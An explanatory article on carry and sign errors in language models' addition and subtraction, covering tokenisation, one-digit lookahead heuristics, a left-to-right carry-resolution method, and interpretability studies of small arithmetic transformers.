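# Carry and Sign Errors in Language Model Addition and Subtraction

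## How a language model writes the answer to a sum

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people give it sums the way they give it any other question. It usually answers short additions and subtractions correctly. But it gets some sums wrong far more often than others that look just as easy on paper, and the wrong digit tends to be in the same place.

These errors get attention partly because language models can succeed at much harder mathematics. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from Google and OpenAI had won medals at international mathematics competitions, yet every model it tested without a code tool became less accurate at plain addition as the numbers grew longer. Anyone who just needs the total can use a calculator, so the errors are mainly interesting as evidence of whether a model adds by a general procedure, which would work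 on numbers nobody has tried, or by a shortcut that works on most of them.

### Tokens and the order of writing

Before a model receives any text, software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the loop that follows. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one (often simply the most probable), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Each new token therefore depends on the question and on the part of the answer already written. The loop never changes an earlier token, so when the answer is 402 and each digit is its own token, the 4 is written first and stays the same while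 the other digits are added.

The number of digits in a token varies between models. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe the early tokenisation of numbers as rather haphazard. The tokeniser for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, built its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring characters in a large body of text, so 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. Developers have since moved towards two more regular schemes. Google's PaLM, the first two generations of Meta's Llama, and Mistral used single-digit tokenisation, in which every digit is a token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits.

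Later models still use both schemes. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models use groups of up to three. Among commercial models from 2025, Bie and colleagues put GPT-5 in the three-digit group. They infer the same for Claude Opus 4.1 because Anthropic's token counter goes up by one for every three digits of a number. For Gemini 2.5, the count goes up by one per digit.

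The GPT tokenisers split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people place commas from the right. The number 8,302,080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding 3,529,456 gives 11,831,536, which becomes 118, 315 and 36. The first token of each number being added ends at the ten-thousands digit, but the first token of the answer ends at the hundred-thousands digit, so the tokens do not line up by place value.

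Token size also affects how much of the answer a model has to work out before it writes anything. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 347 + 231. A model with single-digit tokens writes "5" first and can leave the remaining digits to later runs. A model with three-digit tokens writes "578" as one token, so it has to work out the whole answer in a single run. It has no ordering problem with sums this short, because it writes every digit at once. The problem returns with six-digit numbers, where the model has to get the top three digits right before it has written the lower three.

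### Carrying, borrowing and the mismatch of direction

School addition starts at the other end. The pupil writes one number under the other and begins with the units column. If the digits in a column add up to 10 or more, the pupil writes only the last digit of that total and carries 1 to the next column on the left. It helps to keep two totals apart. The raw column sum is the sum of the digits in a column before any carry arrives, and the full column sum includes the carry. Here is 147 + 255, in the order in which a pupil would work:

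| Column | Raw column sum | Incoming carry | Full column sum | Digit written | Carry passed left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits in the tens column sum to 9, so the column passes on a carry only if it receives one from the units. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does, regardless of any incoming carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that need not write from left to right, states that when two numbers are added, a column propagates its incoming carry if its digits sum to 9. A carry that travels through one or more such columns is a cascading carry.

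If we replace 255 with 252, the units add up to 9 and produce no carry, so the tens stay at 9, the hundreds stay at 3, and the total is 399. Changing the last digit of one number has changed the first digit of the answer from 4 to 3. The same thing can happen with longer numbers. The sum 555,555 + 444,444 is 999,999, while 555,555 + 444,445 is 1,000,000, so anyone writing that answer from the left has to work out the units column before writing the first digit.

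The counterpart of the carry in subtraction is the borrow. When the upper digit in a column is too small, the pupil takes 1 from the next column to the left, which adds 10 to that digit. In 452 − 255, the units need a borrow (12 − 5 = 7). This reduces the tens to 4 − 5, so they need a borrow too (14 − 5 = 9), and the hundreds become 3 − 2 = 1. The result is 197. With 455 in place of 452, no column would need a borrow and the result would be 200. In subtraction, a column passes a borrow along when its two digits are equal.

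The standard method of addition works from right to left, but a language model writes from left to right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trace models' difficulty with addition to this mismatch. Addition can still be done from the left, and people can do it that way. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) describes a teaching method named GASING that starts with the largest place and, when a later column produces a carry, goes back to correct the digit on its left. A model that writes the answer directly cannot make this correction as a pupil with a pencil can, because the earlier digit is already part of the text.

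Both numbers appear in full in the question before the answer begins, so the model has every digit that could affect the first carry. But it must combine those digits internally, within the run that produces the first token.

To subtract 8 from 3, a pupil notices that 8 is the larger number, takes 3 from 8, and puts a minus sign in front of the 5. A model writes −5 from left to right, starting with the minus sign, so it also has to work out which number is larger before it writes anything.

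### Direct answers, kinds of model, and ways to look inside

All of this applies to direct answers, which a model writes without intermediate steps or a calculator. They are the better test of what a model can compute internally. Bie and colleagues asked for them with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." A model that may write out its working can go through the columns from the right and read each carry back from its own text, which removes most of the mismatch.

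How researchers pose a sum also depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Chatbots are instruction-tuned and can take a question in ordinary words. Researchers usually give a base model an unfinished line to continue, such as "147 + 255 =", sometimes with a solved sum in front to show the format.

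Comparing a base model with its further-trained version can show what the later training added, but only if both are public. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) leaves out commercial models because their makers do not offer the base versions. Evidence about base models therefore comes from models that anyone can download, most of which are fairly small.

Researchers can also inspect a downloadable model's activations, the numbers the network computes between question and answer. One tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular quantity from the activations. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained probes on 4,500 additions and tested them on 500 others, using activations from the point where the model was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer. They checked whether a probe could also recover the second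 and third digits. Success would show that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it, since a quantity can be readable in the activations without affecting the output.

An intervention tests whether a model uses particular activations to produce its answer. The researcher changes those activations and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Modular Arithmetic* gives an example in which the model receives 347 + 231, whose answer is 578. The researchers choose a group of neurons (individual computing units in the network) that they suspect handle the units digit. They overwrite these neurons' activations with values recorded while the same model processed 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. If the neurons do handle the units digit, the 8 should change to a 3 and the other digits should stay the same. In the example, the output becomes 573.

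### Algorithm or heuristic

An algorithm for addition, such as column addition from the right, gives the correct result for every pair of numbers, while a heuristic works for most pairs but fails on a predictable class of them. One heuristic for adding two three-digit numbers from the left is to count a carry into a column whenever the digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more, without checking any columns further right.

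For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the rule gives no carry and a hundreds digit of 3. The units digits sum to 12, so the rule gives a carry and a tens digit of 0, which is correct. The units digit is 2, so the answer is 302 instead of 402.

The rule fails only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9 and the units column produces a carry. If the digits are random, the first condition holds for 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs and the second for 45 of 100, so the rule fails on 4.5% of sums. A program that followed this rule would score about 95.5% on a random test while failing every sum with a cascading carry. A program that ran the correct algorithm but slipped at random on one sum in 22 would get almost the same score. Telling the two programs apart requires checking which sums they get wrong, on a test that contains enough of the sums on which the rule should fail.

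A model can score perfectly on an addition test without handling carries correctly. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues report 100% accuracy for Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, on additions of three-digit numbers. To study one digit at a time, they chose additions in which no column produced a carry, so a method that ignored carries would also have scored 100%. Random tests have a milder version of the same weakness. Suppose a heuristic predicts each carry from the three columns to the right instead of one. It gets a given digit of the answer wrong only if all three columns add up to 9 and a carry comes into them from the right, which happens roughly once in 2,000 sums. A test with a few hundred random sums would probably miss this error.

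Researchers disagree about how language models add. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025) attributes current models' performance on elementary addition to pattern matching, while *Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence of organised, digit-by-digit processing. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a well-organised mechanism can still use a heuristic to handle carries.

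A model can wrongly answer 147 + 255 with a number that begins with 3. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann use this sum as an example and explain the error by a one-digit lookahead, the hypothesis that a model estimates the incoming carry from the next column alone. A model can also answer 3 − 8 with 5, which has the right magnitude but lacks the minus sign. Jobanputra and colleagues found that base models often made this error when the result of a subtraction was negative.

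## A correct left-to-right method for addition and subtraction

A model that writes its answer from left to right has to determine the first carry, or the sign, before it writes anything. One method determines both exactly, for numbers of any length, and is short enough to do by hand. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) derived it in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* by training small transformers (networks of the same design as large language models) only on arithmetic, then tracing how the networks computed their answers.

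### Resolving the carries of an addition

The method first labels each column using only its two digits. The label is "carry" if the digits add up to 10 or more and "no carry" if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to 9, the label is "uncertain", because the column produces a carry only if it receives one.

The next step resolves every column labeled "uncertain". An uncertain column takes the result of the column on its right, and any other column keeps its own label. No carry enters the units column, so a units sum of 9 counts as no carry. Each column's resolved carry is 1 if it passes a carry to the left and 0 if it does not.

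Let sᵢ be the raw sum of column i, counting from 0 at the units, and let cᵢ be the carry coming into that column. Then c₀ = 0, and cᵢ₊₁ is 1 if sᵢ ≥ 10, 0 if sᵢ ≤ 8, and cᵢ if sᵢ = 9. The answer digit in column i is the last digit of sᵢ + cᵢ. If the numbers have n digits, cₙ is the extra digit at the front.

Here is 555 + 448:

| Column | Raw column sum | Label | Resolved carry passed left | Incoming carry | Digit written |
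|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | none | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | carry | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The units column has a definite carry. The tens and hundreds columns each add up to 9, so each carries only if the column to its right does, and here both do. The incoming carry raises each sum to 10, so the tens and hundreds digits are 0, the thousands digit is 1, and the answer is 1003.

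Carries still come from the right, but the method resolves all of them before it writes any digits, so it can then write the digits in any order, including from the left. It can also resolve many columns in parallel by merging labels. Two neighbouring labels merge into one label for the pair, which is the left label, or the right one if the left is uncertain. Pairs can then merge into groups of four, and so on. This suits a network, which does many small computations at once but has only a few layers for sequential steps. Designers of electronic adders have long used the same idea to avoid waiting for a carry to pass through every column.

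### Subtraction, and why the sign comes first

For subtraction, the labels come from comparing the two digits in a column. If the upper digit is smaller, the label is "borrow", and if it is larger, the label is "no borrow". Equal digits are "uncertain", because such a column has to borrow only if the column on its right borrows from it. The rule for resolving the uncertain columns is the same as before. Here is 325 − 129:

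| Column | Digits | Label | Resolved borrow | Taken by the column on the right | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 and 1 | no borrow | 0 | 1 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Tens | 2 and 2 | uncertain | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so 9 |
| Units | 5 and 9 | borrow | 1 | 0 | 5 − 9 = −4, so 6 |

The result is 196. Where a difference is negative, the method adds 10 to it, as a pupil does after borrowing.

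Monks (2007) teaches people to subtract this way in *Apprentice Level*, a draft chapter on quick arithmetic for contests and exams. Monks labels each column good, bad or invisible, which correspond to no borrow, borrow and uncertain. The reader subtracts each column separately, then subtracts one more if the first column to the right with unequal digits is bad. In a fifteen-digit example, Monks finds the first four digits of the result this way and notes that they already give a good estimate. Addition works similarly, except that the first column to the right whose digits do not add up to 9 determines whether there is a carry.

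The resolved borrow of the leftmost column also gives the sign. If that column needs to borrow, there is nothing to its left to borrow from, so the first number is smaller than the second and the result is negative. In 325 − 329, the units column needs to borrow. The tens and hundreds columns are uncertain because their digits are equal, so they take on the borrow from the units, and the answer starts with a minus sign.

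The digits then need a different calculation, because continuing to subtract the lower digits from the upper ones would give 996, which is 1000 − 4. To get 4, the method has to subtract each upper digit from the digit below it. A column now borrows when its upper digit is the larger.

| Column | Digits | Label | Resolved borrow | Digit if upper minus lower | Digit if lower minus upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
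| Hundreds | 3 and 3 | uncertain | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 and 2 | uncertain | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Units | 5 and 9 | borrow | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The last column gives 004, and the answer is −4. The switch matters just as much for larger results. For 325 − 456, the method gives the digits 869 without the switch and the correct digits, 131, with it. In general, the switch changes every digit except trailing zeros and the last nonzero digit if it is 5. A model using this method would have to determine the sign before it could get the magnitude right. If it answered 325 − 329 with 4, it would have worked out that the result was negative but left out the minus sign, which is a different error from misjudging which number is larger.

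### What the small models learned

A transformer passes its tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block called an MLP processes the information at each token. Large language models have dozens of layers. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 smaller models, 45 with two to four layers and one with a single layer. Each layer had three or four attention heads. The numbers had 5 to 15 digits, with leading zeros where necessary, and each digit was a separate token. The vocabulary contained only the ten digits, the equals sign and the signs for the four operations. The multiplication and division signs were included for later work. Each training run covered one to four million questions.

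Long cascades are very rare in random sums. A carry that starts in the units and passes through every other column occurs in about 45 of a million random five-digit additions. With ten digits it occurs in about one in two billion, so a training run would almost certainly contain none. Quirke and colleagues therefore enriched the training data with cascades such as 44445 + 55555 = 100000, and with the rare cases in subtraction.

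Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million questions. For models trained on both operations, the limit in the table applies to each operation separately.

| Training | Models | Fewer than 10 errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
| Both, from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Both, starting from a trained addition model | 14 | 10 |

Most of the subtraction-only models fell short of the target accuracy, and size does not explain why. Two six-digit models had the same number of layers and heads and trained for equally long, but started from different random values. One made 2 errors per million and the other made 3,889. So a network of that size can learn to subtract almost perfectly, but training does not reliably produce that result. Training on addition first often helped, though one eleven-digit model trained this way still got more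 than 1% of additions wrong.

Several addition models made no mistakes in a million questions, but they could still have a small error rate. Quirke and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 3.7 errors per million. There are 10 billion possible five-digit additions, so a model at that upper limit would get about 37,000 of them wrong. The labelling method is exact, but a test of this kind can only show that a network comes very close to it.

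### A one-layer model that could not follow a long cascade

The single-layer model in the set made 12,621 errors per million. Quirke and Barez (2023) had already studied this design in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* and found that their model handled 45 + 55 = 100 well but was unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns.

Quirke and colleagues give 0901 as the one-layer model's answer to 555 + 446, which is really 1001. Adding up each column and counting a carry only when the next column's own digits reach 10 produces exactly that answer:

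- The thousands column looks at the hundreds digits, which add up to 9, and gets no carry. The digit is 0.
- The hundreds digits add up to 9, and so do the tens digits, so there is no carry here either. The digit is 9.
- The tens digits add up to 9, but the units add up to 11 and send a carry. The digit is 0.
- The units leave a 1.

This is the same rule that turned 147 + 255 into 302, but it is probably too crude to describe the trained network in general. The pseudocode that Quirke and Barez published for their model checks one column further. It also counts a carry when the next column adds up to 9 and the one after that reaches 10. For 555 + 446 it gives 0001, because the hundreds column now gets its carry but the thousands column still does not.

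Error rates help to choose between the two rules. On random five-digit sums, the cruder rule would be wrong about 17% of the time, and it would also miss 45 + 55. The pseudocode would be wrong 1.35% of the time, or 13,500 times per million, close to the 12,621 errors Quirke and colleagues counted. If their test sums were roughly random, the network usually used digits up to two columns to the right. It may still have written 0901 for this particular sum, because its results on long cascades were erratic.

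Training on more cascades did not fix the problem. Quirke and Barez had already added extra cascades to their training data. Quirke and colleagues say in one passage that this enrichment lowered error, but when describing their search for a better small model, they write that it sped up training without improving accuracy. Adding heads to the single layer did not help either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each.

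Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, later found the same restriction in a one-layer model they trained. Each head concentrated on three adjacent digits, too few for a long cascade of carries. Their formula for an answer digit also uses only three columns, so it gives the wrong digit for some sums. They left out subtraction because it is similar to addition. The similarity holds for borrowing, but addition has no counterpart to the sign or to the reversal of every digit.

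### Testing whether the networks use the resolved carry

A network could score well without using the labelling method, so Quirke and colleagues tested the internal components of a two-layer model for five-digit addition. They took one component at a time, replaced its output with the average over many questions, and recorded which answer digits went wrong. Under the labelling method, the resolved carry out of the tens column can affect the hundreds and everything further left, but never the tens or units. One attention head fit this pattern, since disabling it caused errors in the first four digits of the answer but not in the last two.

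Other heads produced outputs that fell into three clusters, as expected if they compute the three-way label. Swapping in activations from a different question confirmed some steps of the method. It also showed that the network recomputes the carry from the tens before writing the hundreds digit, even though it has already computed it, and uses the earlier value only when the two disagree. This looks like a leftover from training, in which the network first learned a rough version of the carry and later added the accurate one.

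In a harder test, the researchers disabled every component except those they had identified. The addition model stayed accurate. Models trained on both operations became less accurate at subtraction, because the researchers had missed a small group of heads in the last layer that deliver borrows. Restoring these heads brought the accuracy back.

In the models trained on both operations, some heads simultaneously compute the sum, the difference and the reversed difference of two digits. Other heads read the operation from the question and the sign from the answer written so far, and the last layer uses this information to produce the right digit. The selection between addition and subtraction is spread across many dimensions of the network's activity; Quirke and colleagues looked for a simple internal switch and did not find one.

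At least one of these models, although trained only on arithmetic, combines its exact method with a heuristic. It starts estimating the sign of the answer from only the first digit of the question, since a number that begins with 8 or 9 is likely to be the larger of the two. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and Quirke and colleagues think the heuristic makes very high accuracy harder to achieve.

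The most detailed tests cover only a five-digit addition model and six- and eight-digit models trained on both addition and subtraction. The researchers could not read the MLP blocks as directly as the attention heads, so they assigned some steps jointly to a head and a block. They had also discarded two earlier explanations and fitted the final one to their experimental results, so its agreement with those results is weaker support than a successful prediction about a new model would be.

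### Being able to add and learning to add

A more direct way to show that a transformer can add is to set its weights by hand. Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest, started in 2026, for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, supplied the first entries, with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (adjustable numbers), and other contestants have since submitted far smaller networks. The contest lists hand-set networks separately from trained ones, because a hand-set network proves that the design can represent addition but not that training would find the solution. The 99% threshold also does not require an exact method. A rule that determined each digit's incoming carry from only the three columns to its right would fail on about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums, which is well within the 1% allowed.

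Large language models have far more layers and parameters than any of these networks, so their carry errors are unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. But they learned arithmetic under very different conditions. The small models were trained on millions of sums, all in one format, with single-digit tokens and many cascades. A large model learns arithmetic from sums scattered through ordinary text, where long cascades are presumably as rare as chance makes them. A rule that checks only the next column gives the right answer on most short sums, so training on those sums doesn't push a model toward a better rule.

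## Predicting and testing errors from a one-digit carry lookahead

A rule that checks only the next column is easy to test because anyone can list in advance the sums it should get wrong. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues wrote such a rule as a formula, calculated how often it should fail, and compared the result with the errors of several downloadable models.

In February 2025 Baeumel and colleagues posted a preprint of the study, which tested Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B (the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters). The version they published at a workshop that November replaced Gemma-7B with the newer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and added a test of Llama-3-70B and an intervention on the carry in Gemma-2-9B. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

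### The rule as a formula

Suppose a model is adding k numbers and is about to write the digit for some column. Under a one-digit lookahead, it uses the raw sum of the next column to the right, t, but not the carry coming into that column. That unknown carry is at least 0 and at most

c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 1 for two numbers, 3 for four and 9 for ten. The next column therefore passes on a carry of either ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋. If the two values agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, which they can only do by 1, the rule picks one of them at random with equal odds. It then adds this carry to the raw sum of the column it is writing and writes the last digit of the total.

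Here is the rule applied to the hundreds digit of three sums from the paper:

| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Lower carry | Higher carry | Hundreds digit under the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 4 + 9 = 13 | ⌊13 / 10⌋ = 1 | ⌊14 / 10⌋ = 1 | 4 | 440 |
| 147 + 255 | 4 + 5 = 9 | ⌊9 / 10⌋ = 0 | ⌊10 / 10⌋ = 1 | 3 or 4 | 402 |
| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 | 8 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 28 | ⌊28 / 10⌋ = 2 | ⌊31 / 10⌋ = 3 | 8 or 9 | 901 |

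In the last sum, the tens column carries 2 on its own, or 3 if the units carry at least 2 into it. The units add up to 21, so they carry 2, and the first digit should be 9. The rule doesn't use the units, so it gives 8 half the time.

For two numbers, this is almost the same rule that turned 147 + 255 into 302. The earlier rule always left out an uncertain carry, while this one adds it at random with a 50% chance.

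### How accurate the rule should be

Baeumel and colleagues predict the accuracy of the first digit by counting the possible values of t. With two numbers, the raw sum of a column can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only 9 leaves the carry undetermined. The rule is right half the time when the sum is 9 and always right otherwise, so its predicted accuracy is (18 + 0.5) / 19, or 97.4%. With four numbers, nine of the 37 possible values (7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29) leave the carry undetermined, and the predicted accuracy is 87.8%. With ten numbers, 81 of the 91 values do, and the predicted accuracy falls to 55.5%.

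This derivation wrongly treats all column sums as equally likely. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, but ten pairs add up to 9. With random digits, a raw sum of 9 therefore occurs in 10% of columns, not one in 19 (about 5%), and the predicted accuracy for two numbers is 95%.

The same correction works for longer lists of numbers. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, however many digits go into it. For up to ten numbers, c_max equals k − 1, and the carry is open whenever t ends in one of the k − 1 highest digits. This happens with probability (k − 1)/10, and the coin is wrong half the time, so the accuracy is

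1 − (k − 1)/20.

This calculation uses the paper's definitions, but the paper does not report it. It gives 85% for four numbers and 55% for ten, so it barely changes the prediction for long lists. It matters most for two numbers, where it nearly doubles the predicted error rate, from 2.6% to 5%.

Guessing uncertain carries by coin toss is a bigger problem than the counting, though it makes little difference when adding two numbers. The earlier rule always leaves out an uncertain carry, which is slightly more likely to be right, and gets 95.5% of three-digit sums correct, compared with 95% for the coin toss.

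Guessing well makes a large difference when more numbers are added. Diaconis (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, recounts John Holte's result on how often each carry occurs when someone adds long random numbers. With four numbers, carries of 0, 1, 2 and 3 occur in the ratio 1 : 11 : 11 : 1. If the next column's raw sum ends in 7, it needs an incoming carry of 3 to reach the next ten. This happens one time in 24, so the lower value is almost always right. If the raw sum ends in 9, any incoming carry except 0 is enough, so the higher value is right 23 times in 24. The two values are equally likely only when the raw sum ends in 8. A rule that looks at a single column but picks the more likely value would get about 94% of first digits right, rather than 85%.

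The table compares the published prediction with the two recalculated ones. The last column uses Holte's frequencies for long numbers.

| Numbers added | Last digits of t that leave the carry open | Published prediction | Coin toss, random digits | Best guess, random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 97.4% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 8, 9 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 7 to 9 | 87.8% | 85% | 94.2% |
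| 6 | 5 to 9 | 77.3% | 75% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 3 to 9 | 66.4% | 65% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 55.5% | 55% | 91.9% |

Nearly all of the predicted fall in accuracy as the list gets longer comes from assuming that the model guesses blindly whenever the lookahead leaves the carry uncertain, so a one-digit lookahead doesn't by itself imply a steep fall.

### How often a longer lookahead is necessary

When two numbers are added, a lookahead of m columns determines the carry unless each of those columns sums to 9. In random sums, each column does so independently with probability 1/10, so a fraction 10^−m of sums needs more than m digits of lookahead. That is 10% of sums for one digit, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. This calculation, also derived from the paper's definitions, applies to a digit with more than m columns to its right. Two columns always suffice for the hundreds digit, because nothing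 carries into the units.

Measured frequencies agree with this. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that about 0.083% of random five-digit sums contain a cascade of length 4. If a cascade of length 4 means a carry that starts in one column and passes through three more, the calculation gives 0.086%. A carry starts in a given column with probability 0.45 and meets three 9s in a row with probability 0.001, and a five-digit sum can fit such a cascade in two places. The paper also finds that cascades of up to length 4 cover 99.8% of the distribution, the same figure the calculation gives for 50-digit sums.

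A test with 5,000 random sums of long numbers would therefore contain about 500 in which the first digit depends on more than the next column, but only about 5 in which it depends on more than the next three columns.

### Probes for the digits still to come

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at their hypothesis by probing each model just before it wrote the hundreds digit, using a separate linear probe for each answer digit at each layer. In Mistral and the Gemma-2 model they examined, which write one digit per token, the probes predicted the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit poorly, with accuracy for the units digit below 0.24 in every layer. The probes for Llama-3 predicted all three digits, as expected of a model that writes all three in one token.

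Baeumel and colleagues take the low score on the units as evidence that the single-digit models don't use the units when they generate the hundreds digit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the units affect the hundreds digit only by producing a carry or not, and knowing whether there is a carry barely helps to guess the units digit of the answer.

Suppose a probe had access to the units carry and nothing else about the units. The most common units digit is 9 when there is no carry (10 of 55 digit pairs) and 0 when there is one (9 of 45), so guessing these digits would be right 19% of the time. A score below 0.24 is therefore compatible with a model that has worked out the units carry perfectly or one that has ignored it. A probe trained on the carry itself would be a better test.

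### Five kinds of three-digit sum

The models' answers are better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues first gave Mistral and the two Gemma-2 models 5,000 random additions of two numbers between 100 and 899, with totals of at most 999. They asked each sum once on its own and once after a solved example. These are the percentages of correct first digits:

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
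| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Baeumel and colleagues consider these figures a good match for their prediction of 97.4%. The corrected prediction of 95% is still plausible for Gemma-2-2B and Mistral, but Gemma-2-9B is too accurate to fit it. Better guessing can't explain its score either. A rule that looked only at the tens digits and always guessed the likelier carry would get about 96% on this set, helped slightly by the exclusion of totals above 999. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, which is well over a hundred more correct sums, too many to be luck. It must be using the units digits to write the hundreds digit on at least some sums.

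To find where the errors fall, Baeumel and colleagues then built five sets of 100 sums, one for each way a carry can or can't reach the hundreds. The table gives the accuracy of the hundreds digit.

| Kind of sum | Example | Carry under the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
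| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Carry from the units cascades to the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 0 or 1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No carry, tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 0 or 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The single-digit models make nearly all their errors on the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, as the hypothesis predicts. One of these sets contains sums like 256 + 142, which involve no carry and are as easy for a pupil as 231 + 124. Mistral still got 29 of 100 such sums wrong, which a general difficulty with carrying would not explain. The models have trouble predicting whether there will be a carry, even when there is none.

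The error rates fit less well. Guessing the carry at random would give 0.50 on both hard sets, and every score is higher. A bias toward or against carrying can't explain this either. A model that used only the tens and hundreds digits couldn't tell that 246 + 155 needs a carry into the tens and 256 + 142 doesn't, since the tens digits add up to 9 in both. If it added a carry to the hundreds on a share p of such sums, it would be right on a share p of the cascade set and 1 − p of the other set. The two scores would then add up to 1 for any p, but scores above 0.50 on both sets add up to more than 1.

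They add up to 1.43 for Gemma-2-2B, 1.48 for Mistral and 1.74 for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 sums in each set, chance could shift these totals by roughly 0.1 or 0.15, so none of the models fits a strict one-digit lookahead. Unless the two sets differ in some other way that a model could use, information about the units reaches the first digit, but not reliably.

Baeumel and colleagues say Gemma-2-9B scored 0.94 on the cascade set because it tends to add a carry when unsure. By the same reasoning, that tendency alone would produce a very low score on the other hard set, where the model scored 0.80. Both scores would result if the model determined the carry correctly on 74% of these sums and guessed on the rest, adding a carry more often than not.

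*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for scores between 50% and 100%, which is that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and sometimes misjudge it near the threshold.

The scores on the five sets also don't fully account for the errors on random sums. Weighting the scores by how often each kind of sum occurs gives an expected accuracy between 98% and 99% for Gemma-2-9B, close to the 98.8% it achieved. For Mistral, the expected accuracy is roughly 97%, but it got 94.0% on the random sums when given no example. That gap is too large to be chance, so the small sets were probably easier than the random sums in some way other than carrying.

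The formula leaves out how later digits depend on what the model has already written. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that started with 3 tended to write 391. The formula predicts 301, because the units add up to 11 and send a carry to the tens. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that started with 4 tended to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that after a wrong first digit, the models produce remaining digits that keep the answer numerically close to the correct result. In tests of the hypothesis, only the first wrong digit is therefore clean evidence about the carry.

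Llama-3-8B, which writes the whole answer as one token, is the exception in the table, with perfect scores on both hard sets. Its scores show that a network of this size can account for the units when computing the hundreds if both are in the same token.

### Adding more than two numbers

Baeumel and colleagues also built similar sets of 5,000 sums with three to eleven numbers each. First-digit accuracy falls as the list of numbers grows, and Mistral and Gemma-2 stay below the predicted accuracy when they get no example. With eight or more numbers, the models do clearly worse than predicted. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that such long sums are rare in training data.

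In their abstract, Baeumel and colleagues call the heuristic an upper bound on performance, but that holds only for a model that guesses by coin toss. A model with the same one-digit lookahead and sensible guesses could stay above 90% even with ten numbers, so scores near or below the coin-toss curve don't show that the lookahead is one digit long. Accuracy would also fall with longer lists under almost any explanation, since there is more to add.

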